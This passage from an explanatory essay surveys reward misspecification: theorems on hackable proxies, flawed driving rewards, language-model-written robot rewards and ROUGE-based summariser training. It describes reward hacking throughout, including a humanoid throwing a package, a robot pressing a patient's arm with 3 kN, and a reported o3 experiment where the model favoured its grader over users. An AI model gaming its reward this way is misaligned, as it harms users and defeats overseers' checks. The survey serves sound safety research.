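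The final summary is still better than the first one because the policy began with so many idle units. If it had begun with 2.5 units on each quality, the two summaries would have been equally good. If it had begun with more, full optimisation would have made the summary worse. The same crude proxy can therefore help a poor policy and harm a good one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility to any given level u or below. The minimum of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and for every u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. In other words, moving far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. They also prove the converse, that the guarantee fails without compactness. Diminishing returns or rising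 costs help to meet the compactness condition, because a trade that is worthwhile at first becomes harmful later.

The theorem does not apply to the square-root example because accuracy there cannot fall below zero. But a summary that invents scenes can be worse than an uninformative one, so suppose invention makes accuracy negative. Each unit below zero lowers quality by one point and frees another unit for coverage. At a = −6 and c = 16, quality is 4 − 6 = −2. At a = −15 and c = 25, it is −10. How low quality falls depends on how much a summary can invent, and the proxy contains no information about that.

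The paper's example is a system that recommends online content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but the proxy includes only two of them. Optimising any of the six pairs eventually lowered total utility below its starting point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is for the system to hold the omitted attributes constant, if it can, so that an increase in a suitable proxy is a real improvement. In the summary example, holding accuracy at 2 would stop the policy at c = 8, where quality peaks along its path. But holding attributes constant is difficult when nobody has listed them. The second is for a person to keep updating the proxy to cover the attributes that matter most at each stage. This provably helps if the system changes the world slowly enough between updates and doesn't waste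 resources. For summaries, someone would have to keep reading the output and judging what most needed improvement, instead of writing a better formula.

### Proxies that are safe under any optimisation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume diminishing returns or something similar. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, make no such assumption and ask when improving a proxy can never make the true result worse. They call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

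J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J is a policy's expected total reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable, as long as the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. It gives some plans the same score when one is better, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. Roughly, an omission is safe if everything omitted matters less in total than any single thing the proxy includes. In this example the kitchen matters exactly as much as each included room, which is also safe. A reward for summaries is unlikely to pass this test, because the small details that make up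 a theme can matter a great deal in total.

The kitchen proxy also stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point on each of the proxy and the true reward. Another cleans the whole house 40 per cent of the time and otherwise does nothing. On average it earns 0.8 on the proxy and 1.2 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks it below the attic-only policy even though it is better.

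Skalse and colleagues prove that when the set of policies includes a continuous range of random behaviour, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The simplest version of the proof uses a policy that is best on both measures, a policy that is worst on both, and lotteries that choose between them at random. For any other policy π, some lottery that chooses the best policy with probability α matches π on the true reward, and another that chooses it with probability β matches π on the proxy. If α and β differ, a lottery with a probability halfway between them is better than π on one measure and worse on the other, so the pair is hackable. For an unhackable pair, α and β must therefore be equal for every policy, which means the two rewards produce the same ranking.

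This version requires an agent that can toss a coin once and stick to the result. Skalse and colleagues use a geometric argument to cover agents that choose afresh at each step. The result also holds if we consider only policies with a nearly optimal proxy reward, because these still include a continuous range. The theorem is relevant to language models because they usually choose words at random from a probability distribution.

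For any true reward and any finite set of policies in which at least two behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward and is not constant. We can find one by gradually changing the true reward until it reverses the order of two policies. Just before the first reversal, some policies must be tied, and the reward at that point no longer distinguishes between them but reverses nothing. If a program only has to choose the best of nine finished summaries, for example, a simplified score can be safe. However, the theorem does not provide a way to find that score without already knowing the true ranking.

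Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. A proxy counts as hackable if it ranks a single pair of policies in the wrong order, even if training would never encounter either one. They say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. Their theorem removes the hope of a useful simplified reward that is safe under all circumstances, but it does not establish how much harm a particular proxy will do.

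### Proxies that are right in ordinary cases

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) consider unhackability too demanding to be useful. They start from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward for the situations and actions that the base policy produces. They define hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy achieves. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same threshold and proves that its method for correcting rewards keeps the true reward from falling below it.

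Whether the square-root example counts as hacking depends on the definition. Coverage is a hackable proxy in Skalse and colleagues' sense, because it ranks c = 10, a = 0 above the much better c = 5, a = 5. But optimising coverage fully raises quality from 2.83 to 3.16, so it is not hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

With a base policy, it is possible to calculate how much optimisation a proxy can withstand. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If both rewards have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, it works out as:

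improvement ≥ r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²)

In this formula, r is the correlation, m is the new policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the base policy's. The proof splits the true reward into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is unrelated to it under the base policy. The remainder could be very low for the behaviour the new policy adopts, and the possible loss grows as the new policy moves further from the base policy.

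Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.8 with the true reward, and its scores follow a bell curve. If the new policy produces only summaries that the proxy ranks in the top half of the base policy's output, the bound guarantees that the true reward improves by at least 0.28 standard deviations. For the top tenth, the bound is −0.06, and for the top hundredth it is −3.6. These are worst cases, so a negative bound means that the correlation no longer guarantees an improvement, but it doesn't predict when quality will start to fall. If the true scores also follow a bell curve and the correlation holds throughout, keeping the top tenth improves the true reward by 1.4 standard deviations.

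Laidlaw and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Developers of language models already use a related one, the KL penalty, which compares the probabilities of individual actions. Based on their theory, Laidlaw and colleagues propose instead comparing how often each policy encounters each combination of situation and action, with χ² as the measure of distance. In tests on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose and language-model training, this method achieved higher true reward than the usual penalty. It still requires a decent base policy, and it prevents unusually good summaries as well as bad ones.

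The same difficulty affects reward models, which can be accurate on average and still lead to a bad policy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) bounds the error in a policy's estimated reward by combining the reward model's error on its training data with a factor that grows as the policy moves away from those data. For example, if a reward model correctly gives 9,999 of 10,000 typical summaries a score of 5, but gives the other one 10 when it is worth 0, its mean squared error is only 0.01. A policy that always wrote the overrated summary would then have an estimated reward of 10 when its true reward was 0.

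How far training moves towards that summary depends on the penalty. Maximising reward with a KL penalty of strength β gives a new policy π whose probability for each output y is proportional to:

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref is the original policy and r is the learned reward. With β at 1, the overrated summary goes from 0.01 per cent of outputs to about 1.5 per cent, and average true quality is still 4.9. With β at 0.5, it makes up about 69 per cent of outputs, and average quality falls to 1.6. The reward model's error on the original data is the same in both cases. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) accordingly evaluates learned rewards by the true reward of the policies they produce. The shortfall from the best achievable result is called regret, and a low prediction error does not guarantee low regret.

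### How much a designer would have to specify

Most of these theorems support the claim that omissions can do harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, address the other claim, about the work of supplying what is missing. They study a highly capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes, and calculate how much information about the designer's preferences the reward must contain for the results to be acceptable. Under their assumptions, the number of bits is at least:

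(1 / p) × D

Here p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the outcome that is most attainable on average. D is a statistical distance between the required level of performance and roughly what the agent would achieve by maximising an arbitrary reward, and it grows as acceptable outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p arises because, when circumstances make one good outcome unattainable, the reward has to lead the agent to another.

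If the required level is 0.5, an arbitrary reward achieves 0.001 and p is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than the text of many novels. Marklund and colleagues get far larger figures for an agent that maintains a company's software, because they suppose that one outcome might take terabytes to specify and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But specifying an outcome in full takes more information than picking out an acceptable one, unless acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

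The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. This isn't true of summaries, because changing one adjective seldom changes a summary's quality much. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes with identical value and argue that the bound can remain large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. The result makes it plausible that rewards for open-ended tasks are very hard to specify, but it doesn't prove this for summarising a book.

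They also prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, optimising some proxy by some limited amount improves on a policy with no information about the task, provided that uninformed policies are not all equally good. In the square-root example, stopping at c = 8 gives most of the available benefit. Experiments on short summaries have measured a similar rise and fall, but a designer cannot use the theorem to work out where to stop on a new task.

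### Policies that fall short of the optimum

The results on omitted attributes and on the information a safe reward needs both describe an agent that takes optimisation to its limit. Language model training stops much earlier and may never find the highest-scoring behaviour, so the predicted damage is less certain. However, experiments with deliberately faulty rewards suggest that stronger agents exploit such rewards more.

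Even with a correct reward, training can also fail if it stops short of the optimum. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training permits a nearly optimal policy with the wrong goal. In the video game where an agent learns to run to the right instead of collecting the coin, suppose the coin is at the right-hand end in 99 per cent of training levels. Always running to the right can then earn 99 per cent of the maximum reward. The paper shows that training to minimise the largest shortfall from the maximum reward on any level avoids this, because a policy that ignores the coin does badly on the rare levels where the coin is elsewhere.

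Alex Turner, who had earlier proved theorems about optimal policies, raised a more fundamental objection in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022). He argues that in common forms of reinforcement learning, reward determines which computations training strengthens, but the finished policy does not necessarily pursue reward. Training reinforces an exploit only if the policy tries it, so what the policy learns may have little to do with the highest-scoring behaviour. On this view, a correct theorem about reward maximisers may not apply to the agents that training produces.

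This is a good reason not to infer a model's goals from its reward function. A model that has learned to write accurate summaries might keep doing so even if inaccurate ones would score slightly higher, because it never tries the alternative. The objection applies less well to systems that search through possible actions for the one with the highest predicted reward, since they pursue reward fairly directly. In OpenAI's experiment with o3, the model increasingly favoured its grader's preferences over those of users, which suggests that training can sometimes produce something close to reward-seeking in a language model too. The experiment used only one model, with artificially implanted beliefs, so it does not show how common this is.

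Turner's argument also leaves much of the case against faulty rewards intact, because training can make a policy worse even if the policy doesn't pursue reward. A reward for naming characters can lead to a bare list of names even if the model never produces one early in training. In each round, some summaries happen to name one more character than the others, and training makes those summaries more likely.

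## Writing reward code for driving and robots

A reward function for driving should be much easier to write than one for summarising a novel. A simulator already stores the car's speed, position and collisions as numbers, so the programmer only has to decide which matter and by how much. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined how well researchers had done this. They reviewed 19 papers that trained driving policies by reinforcement learning and studied ten of them in detail. Only one of the ten fully described its learning problem, which includes the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the events that end a drive. Knox and colleagues had to ask the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

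They then applied eight checks, most of which need no training run. A reward function that fails any of the first four has a flaw, while failing one of the last four is only a warning.

| What the check looks for | Result or example from driving |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a way of driving instead of a result | Clear cases in 13 of 19 papers |
| A ranking of two drives that people would reject | 7 of 9 reward functions scored a crash above staying parked |
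| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 reward functions |
| Loopholes that a policy can learn | A racing car that always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| Missing results | Example: no term for the passengers' experience |
| The same result counted twice | Example: a collision penalty plus a penalty for repair costs |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described their process |
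| An incomplete description of the problem | 9 of 10 papers |

Two of the rows cover nine reward functions because cars could not collide in the tenth paper's task.

The reward functions in the 13 papers in the first row encouraged habits that usually go with good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking, or not changing lanes. These habits are sometimes wrong. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Hints in the form that Ng, Harada and Russell proved safe would avoid this problem. But eight of the ten closely studied papers contained rewards for such habits, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed such a guarantee.

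### A crash that scores higher than staying parked

The check on rankings compares two drives that anyone could easily rank. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked.

CARLA is an open driving simulator, and the 2017 paper that introduced it used this reward:

r = Δd + 0.05Δv − 0.00002Δc − 2Δs − 2Δo

Here Δd is the progress along the route in metres, Δv the change in speed in km/h, and Δc the change in collision damage, from 0 for none to 1 for a total loss. The last two terms penalise overlap with the pavement and with the opposite lane. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 1 km and a final speed of 60 km/h. In the crash, the car has left its lane completely and is a total loss. The totals are:

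completed drive: 1000 + 3 = 1003

crash halfway: 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2 ≈ 501

parked: 0

The reward function gives the crash 501 more points than staying parked. Destroying the car subtracts 0.00002 points, which driving another fiftieth of a millimetre adds back.

A larger penalty would correct the ranking but might still allow far too much risk. With a penalty of 1,000 points per crash, the second drive would score about −499, well below the parked car. But a policy that crashed twice for every drive it completed would still score higher than staying parked, because 1003 − 2 × 499 is slightly more than zero. For driving to score higher than parking only when the car completes at least 100,000 of these drives per crash, the penalty would have to be about 100 million points.

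To check how much risk a reward function tolerates, Knox and colleagues work out how often a car can crash before driving scores no higher than staying put. For example, the reward function in a 2018 paper on crossing intersections gave 1 point for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. A successful crossing scores 0.8, waiting until time runs out scores −1, and a crash halfway scores −10.1. These outcomes are in the right order, but driving scores higher than waiting once the car manages slightly more than five crossings per crash. Knox and colleagues estimate that none of the nine reward functions they reviewed required safer driving than that of a legally drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety hardly matters, and the estimates depend on assumed speeds and distances. Those assumptions would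 have to be wrong by a very large factor for the other eight to require acceptably safe driving.

Researchers may have had a practical reason for such small penalties. An agent that has barely started to learn crashes constantly, so a large penalty for each crash may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. Either approach lets designers base the final penalty on how bad a crash is, rather than on what makes learning easier.

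Even progress towards the destination is hard to define. If it is measured as the share of the route covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would much prefer the second. How bad it is to end up halfway also depends on whether the passenger is going to the chemist for urgent medicine or a snack.

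The terms are also hard to combine because they come in different units. The reviewers suggest converting everything into money, which is more practical than it sounds because governments already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation used a figure of $11.6 million per statistical life, but there is no comparable price for a summary that misses the theme of a novel.

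### Tuning until the result looks right

Knox and colleagues learned from the designers how the rewards in eight of the ten papers were chosen. All eight began as a weighted sum. The designers trained an agent, then changed the weights or the terms until they were satisfied with what it learned. This process catches some mistakes. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that the designers had already seen and removed them.

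However, a reward tuned by trial and error may suit only the agent it was tuned on. Designers often stop the trial runs early to save time, then train the final agent for longer. If they compare several learning algorithms, the comparison favours the one they used for tuning. Trial and error is less of a problem when designers only adjust hints that are separate from the true reward, or when watching the agent teaches them more about what they want.

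In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth, Knox and colleagues traced bad rewards to overfitting and to invalid task specifications, meaning rewards whose total favours the wrong behaviour. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues note in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) that practitioners had trouble even with Hungry-Thirsty, a small test task in which an agent needs food and water and the reward has only four weights.

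Scoring each situation by itself can get such a task wrong even when every score looks sensible, because the agent maximises the total over time. Suppose the aim is to keep the agent fed, and the designer gives 1 point per step for being neither hungry nor thirsty, half a point for being hungry but not thirsty, and nothing otherwise. An agent that never eats and stands beside the water for 100 steps earns 50 points. If it instead walks between food and water, and is neither hungry nor thirsty for 40 steps but thirsty for the other 60, it earns only 40.

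Longer training or a larger network can also expose a fault that did not show during tuning. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) with rewards they deliberately made wrong in three ways. Some had the right terms with the wrong weights. Others replaced a quantity with a different measure of the same idea, or measured the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. They then varied the agents' capability, for example by changing the size of the network. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true reward, and in some cases the true reward fell abruptly once the agents passed a certain level of ability.

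In one simulation, cars had to merge onto a motorway. The goal was a short average journey time, but the reward was average speed. Smaller networks let the waiting cars merge. Larger ones learned to hold them back, so traffic on the main road stayed fast while the cars on the slip road stood still. A designer who had tuned the reward with a small network would not have noticed the problem.

These agents were small by today's standards, and studies of language models have had mixed results on whether more capable models hack their rewards more. The abrupt drops still make trial and error a less reliable safeguard, because good behaviour from one agent doesn't show how a stronger one will behave under the same reward.

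For some tasks, judging attempts is quicker than writing reward code. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by having a person compare pairs of short clips about 900 times, which took less than an hour. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same task, and it produced a less elegant flip. This evidence covers only one movement, which almost anyone can recognise in a clip lasting a second or two, and the people who judged the result had developed the comparison method.

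### Checking a reward against a person's rankings

Comparisons can also test a hand-written reward before anyone trains an agent on it. The trajectory alignment coefficient, which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures how far a reward function ranks attempts at a task in the same order as a person does:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the reward function ties, and Y is the number that only the person ties. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Adding hints of the safe form does not change the result, as long as all the attempts begin the same way.

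Suppose a driving reward gives 10 for a completed drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that completes 90 per cent of its drives and crashes in the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it scores above a parked car. A sensible person would leave it parked. If the reward's ranking matches the person's on the other five pairs among these four options, P is 5, Q is 1 and the coefficient is 0.67. That looks respectable even though the one disagreement is about whether to let a dangerous car onto the road, because the coefficient counts disagreements equally, regardless of how serious they are.

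In the 2025 study, 11 practitioners chose between finished reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty. Their success rate at picking rewards that trained good policies rose by 41 per cent when they saw the coefficient. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. One of the authors acted as the domain expert and ranked 148 pairs of video clips. The participants watched 15 of these pairs to learn what the expert wanted.

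Both groups saw the total reward that their current weights gave to each clip. Six participants also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward. Agents trained on rewards from participants who saw the coefficient landed on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 20 per cent for the other group. The participants who saw the coefficient also found the work less demanding.

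The difference is barely statistically significant. The lower average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which with five people can only happen if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four people's hardly ever did. A single extra success or failure would therefore have changed the comparison substantially. The more reliable finding is that most of the unaided experts did very badly on a standard exercise where the terms were already in the code and only the weights were missing.

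The coefficient did not save much work either. Participants adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore went on to learn rewards directly from people's rankings. The coefficient also doesn't test how the reward function scores behaviour that appears in none of the clips. If no clip showed a lander hovering for ever to collect points, the reward function could match the expert's preferences on all 148 pairs and still reward hovering.

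### Letting a language model write the code

Researchers sometimes call the manual process "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. A language model can do this work instead. In Eureka, which Ma and colleagues introduced in 2023, a model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, its fellows programme and the University of Edinburgh, compares such systems and includes an actual run on a task where a robot arm has to press a button.

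The language model began the run by writing eight reward functions. Eureka trained a separate policy on each for a million steps and measured how often each policy pressed the button. The best policy pressed it 89 per cent of the time, and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best reward function and gave the model a record of how that function's terms for reaching, pressing and centring had changed during training. The model then revised the code, and the cycle repeated.

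Rewards written by systems of this kind have outperformed those written by people. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared Eureka's rewards with those supplied with two robotics benchmarks. On 12 tabletop tasks, policies trained on Eureka's rewards succeeded 87 per cent of the time, against 74 per cent for the benchmark's detailed hand-written rewards. Policies trained on a simple reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise succeeded only 17 per cent of the time, because an untrained policy succeeds so rarely that it has almost nothing to learn from.

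The comparison was unequal, however, because the hand-written rewards were fixed, while each automated search trained 20 policies per tabletop task before returning its best reward. A person with the same 20 training runs might have improved the hand-written reward too. The result still shows that a language model can do much of the coding and tuning with little human help, as long as the benchmark identifies which policies succeeded.

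A reward function can succeed on a benchmark without producing the intended behaviour. In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. Eureka found a reward that led the humanoid to throw the package there instead. The benchmark counted this as a success, and Eureka could not detect the problem because its feedback was only numerical.

Lee and colleagues built a system called RDA that also looks at the robot. A model that handles both images and text splits the instruction into smaller steps, watches each trained policy and scores how well it carries out each step. In one round on the package task, it noticed that the robot was leaning its torso on the box instead of using both hands. It rewrote the reward roughly as follows:

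reward for pushing = forward movement of the box × min(left-hand contact, right-hand contact)

If either hand loses contact, the product is zero, so the robot no longer earns any reward for pushing with its torso. The robot was already getting the package to the target, but over several rounds its score for following the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. Across the four humanoid tasks, RDA averaged 0.70 on this measure and Eureka averaged 0.47, though RDA's success rate was slightly lower.

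GPT-4.1 gave these scores, and GPT-5 wrote and revised the rewards. Both are OpenAI models and may overlook the same things, so the scores are better evidence that there was an improvement than of how large it was. The package example is more persuasive because anyone can see the difference between throwing a box and pushing it.

### How much the revisions contribute

Many variations on this loop now exist, and their inventors have tested them on different tasks with different training budgets. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces BIRD, a benchmark that puts 14 of them into a common framework, and compares six under similar conditions. REvolve, which keeps a varied population of rewards instead of a single winner, did best overall, and the other five performed similarly to one another.

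They also tested 30 individual design choices, switching each one on in up to three of the systems across nine tasks. Only four clearly helped: judging each reward by the saved version of the policy that scored highest on it instead of the last version, summarising the feedback, using task success as the measure of a reward, and letting the model see its last four turns. Neither advice on reward engineering in the prompt nor access to the simulator's source code showed a clear benefit. Combining several simple choices produced two systems that outperformed all six published ones.

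Revising the code also helped less than the description of the loop suggests. The researchers allowed Eureka 16 reward functions per task and varied how it used them, from 16 guesses in a single round to 16 successive versions of one reward. The choice made little difference on seven of ten tasks. A single round did worst on the other three, where the robot had to open a drawer, insert a peg, or pick up and place an object, so feedback seems to matter mainly on harder tasks.

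The revisions also did not bring the code closer to the reward that the benchmark's designers had written. The researchers measured this with a distance between reward functions that is 0 when two functions lead to the same best policies and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On the ten tabletop tasks, the distance rose slightly for every method over five rounds, and it did not predict how well the policies performed. Several different formulas can evidently train a robot to open a drawer. Someone writing a reward therefore does not have to find the one correct formula, but it is also hard to assess a reward by comparing its code with a trusted example, since a very different program may work just as well.

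All this takes a lot of computing. The main experiments consisted of about 1,500 searches, most of which trained 40 policies each, and the language models processed around 2.2 billion tokens. That may still cost less than an engineer's time. But every search needs a way to identify the best policy, either a benchmark score or an evaluation by another model.

### High scores for strange behaviour

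Two of the BIRD paper's authors rated 257 video clips to check whether the scores matched what a person would want. They judged whether the robot completed its task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally. They did not know which system had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. Because there were only two raters, both familiar with the tasks, the results are best treated as preliminary.

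On Meta-World, a set of simple tasks for a robot arm, their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores closely, with a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.36 on Assistax, where a robot helps a patient with feeding or scratching an itch, and 0.26 on HumanoidBench, where a humanoid has to walk or crawl.

A low correlation between benchmark scores and human ratings can mean that the scores are wrong or that the raters could not see what mattered. On Assistax, the arm often reached the patient in a plausible pose, but the camera was too far away to show whether the tool was touching the right place, so the raters tended to give higher marks than the benchmark did.

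On HumanoidBench, the problem was mostly the reward function. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's hand-written reward, but the robots flailed their way forward and the raters judged all nine policies unnatural. To test whether the odd movements came from reinforcement learning rather than the reward, the researchers programmed two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward. The benchmark's formula for walking, which combines an upright posture, forward speed and low effort, can therefore reward movements that people would not call walking.

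In the Assistax benchmark, a robot that scratched a simulated patient's itch scored well on the main reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons. That is about the weight of a 300 kg object, and enough to cause severe pain. A separate reward that represents patients' preferences gave the same policy a poor score, so the simulator provided enough information to detect the problem, but the score that most of the systems used to select policies gave it too little weight.

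Replacing the benchmark with a model's ratings does not solve this yet. The judge in the study, Claude Opus 5, was about as accurate as the human raters on bad policies. On the best policies, its ratings differed from the benchmark by an average of about 0.42 on a 0-to-1 scale, nearly double the human raters' 0.23. The samples are small, but if the pattern holds, the judge becomes less useful when the search starts to find good policies. The two human raters agreed with each other much less about naturalness than about completion, so some of the disagreement comes from the question of what counts as natural.

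### A written reward as evidence of intent

All these systems treat the current reward or score as a correct statement of the goal until somebody changes it. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the agent instead infers which true goals would have led a competent designer to write that reward.

He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, give the formula for this:

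P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × Σ true reward earned in each training situation)

The sum measures how much true reward the agent would earn by following the written reward. A designer is more likely to write a reward that makes this sum large, and a larger β means that they make fewer mistakes. Given the written reward, Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

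Suppose a car's designer has tested it only on dry roads. There are three equally likely possibilities for what the designer wants: ice does not matter, driving on ice is very bad, or comfort matters much more than the written reward implies. The designer chose between two rewards. Under the first two possibilities, the reward they wrote scores 3 on dry roads and the alternative scores 1. Under the third, the written reward scores 1 and the alternative scores 3.

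With β at 1, the chance of writing this reward is e³ / (e³ + e¹), or 88 per cent, under each of the first two possibilities and 12 per cent under the third. After seeing the reward, the car should give the first two a probability of 47 per cent each and the third 6 per cent. The car learns a lot about comfort from the tests but nothing about ice, because none of the tests included ice.

The car now reaches an icy short cut. Taking it is worth 5 if ice does not matter and −20 if it does, while a dry detour is worth 3 either way. A car that followed the written reward literally would take the short cut, because the reward has no term for ice. A car that used the probabilities would calculate an expected value of about −7 for the short cut and take the detour, even though nobody had told it that ice was dangerous.

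He and Dragan use the same uncertainty to help the designer. Their system looks for a new situation, perhaps an icy road, where the designer's answer would narrow down the possible goals the most, and asks for a reward that works there. They tested it with simulated designers and robotics experts on a simplified task where a car had to change lanes in traffic. Compared with waiting for failures to turn up, it found more difficult test situations and improved the car's behaviour in new situations more quickly.

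Designers can write a separate reward for each situation instead of one formula that works everywhere. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner and colleagues combined rewards written this way, and people found the method less of a burden than writing a single reward. This makes sense given the Lunar Lander study, where experts had to find one set of eight weights that satisfied every comparison at once.

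However, the agent can only consider possibilities that its designer has enabled it to represent. The reward in He and Dragan's driving task is a weighted sum of six features. If ice is not among them, no amount of uncertainty about the weights will make the car avoid it. The designer can add a feature only after realising that it is missing. The system also works best when the situations available during development include everything the car will meet later.

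A language model that summarises books needs fewer hints in its reward than a robot does, because it can usually write a passable summary before reinforcement learning begins. An untrained car almost never reaches its destination, so designers added hints to the driving rewards, and these hints caused many of the faults. In that respect, writing a reward for text may be easier than experiments with robots suggest.

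In another respect, the driving and robot examples make the problem look easier than it is. RDA could correct the robot that leaned on the package because the simulator reported each hand's contact, and the language model only had to multiply by the smaller number. The 3-kilonewton scratch was also in the simulator's data for any reward function to use. A program that scores a summary of *Pride and Prejudice* has the text, but no variable for whether the text explains why Elizabeth changes her mind about Darcy. Even excellent reward code would have to get that judgement from another model or from a person who has read the book.

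## Training on word overlap and on human preferences: short summaries

Hand-written and learned rewards are easiest to compare on short summaries, because a labeler can read the whole source in a minute or two before judging the summary. Between 2017 and 2020, several research groups trained summarisers with different rewards, mostly on news articles and Reddit posts, and asked people to rate the summaries.

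The hand-written reward in these experiments was usually ROUGE, which stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation. *ROUGE* (2004) introduced it as a family of scores for evaluating finished summaries against ones that people had written. ROUGE-1 counts shared words. If the reference summary has m words, the new summary has n, and they share k, then:

recall = k / m

precision = k / n

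F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L uses the same formulas, but k is the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

Suppose the reference is "the captain forgives his brother":

| Summary | True? | ROUGE-1 F1 | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the captain never forgives his brother | No | 0.91 | 0.91 |
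| his brother forgives the captain | No | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| he finally pardons his sibling | Yes | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The summary with "never" contains all five words of the reference, so its recall is 1. Five of its six words are in the reference, so its precision is 5/6. The true summary shares only the word "his" with the reference, so its recall and precision are both 1/5.

The ROUGE-L score does fall when the captain and his brother change places, because only two words still appear in the right order. Lin (2004), who created ROUGE, used a similar example in a workshop talk. If the reference is "police killed the gunman", counting short word sequences gives the same score to "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police", while ROUGE-L gives them 0.75 and 0.5. But in the table, the sentence that swaps the captain and his brother still gets twice the ROUGE-L score of the correct paraphrase.

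### Higher scores and broken sentences

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, used ROUGE-L as a reward on a collection of CNN and Daily Mail articles with summaries of about 50 words. They first trained a model by imitation, raising the probability of each next word in the reference summary. Then they continued with reinforcement learning. For each article, the model wrote one summary by drawing words at random from its probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. Training minimised this loss:

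L_RL = (r(most probable) − r(random)) × log p(random)

Training therefore makes the random summary more likely if it has the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely if it has the lower one.

Paulus and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of the two methods. For 100 test articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, without knowing which model had written it.

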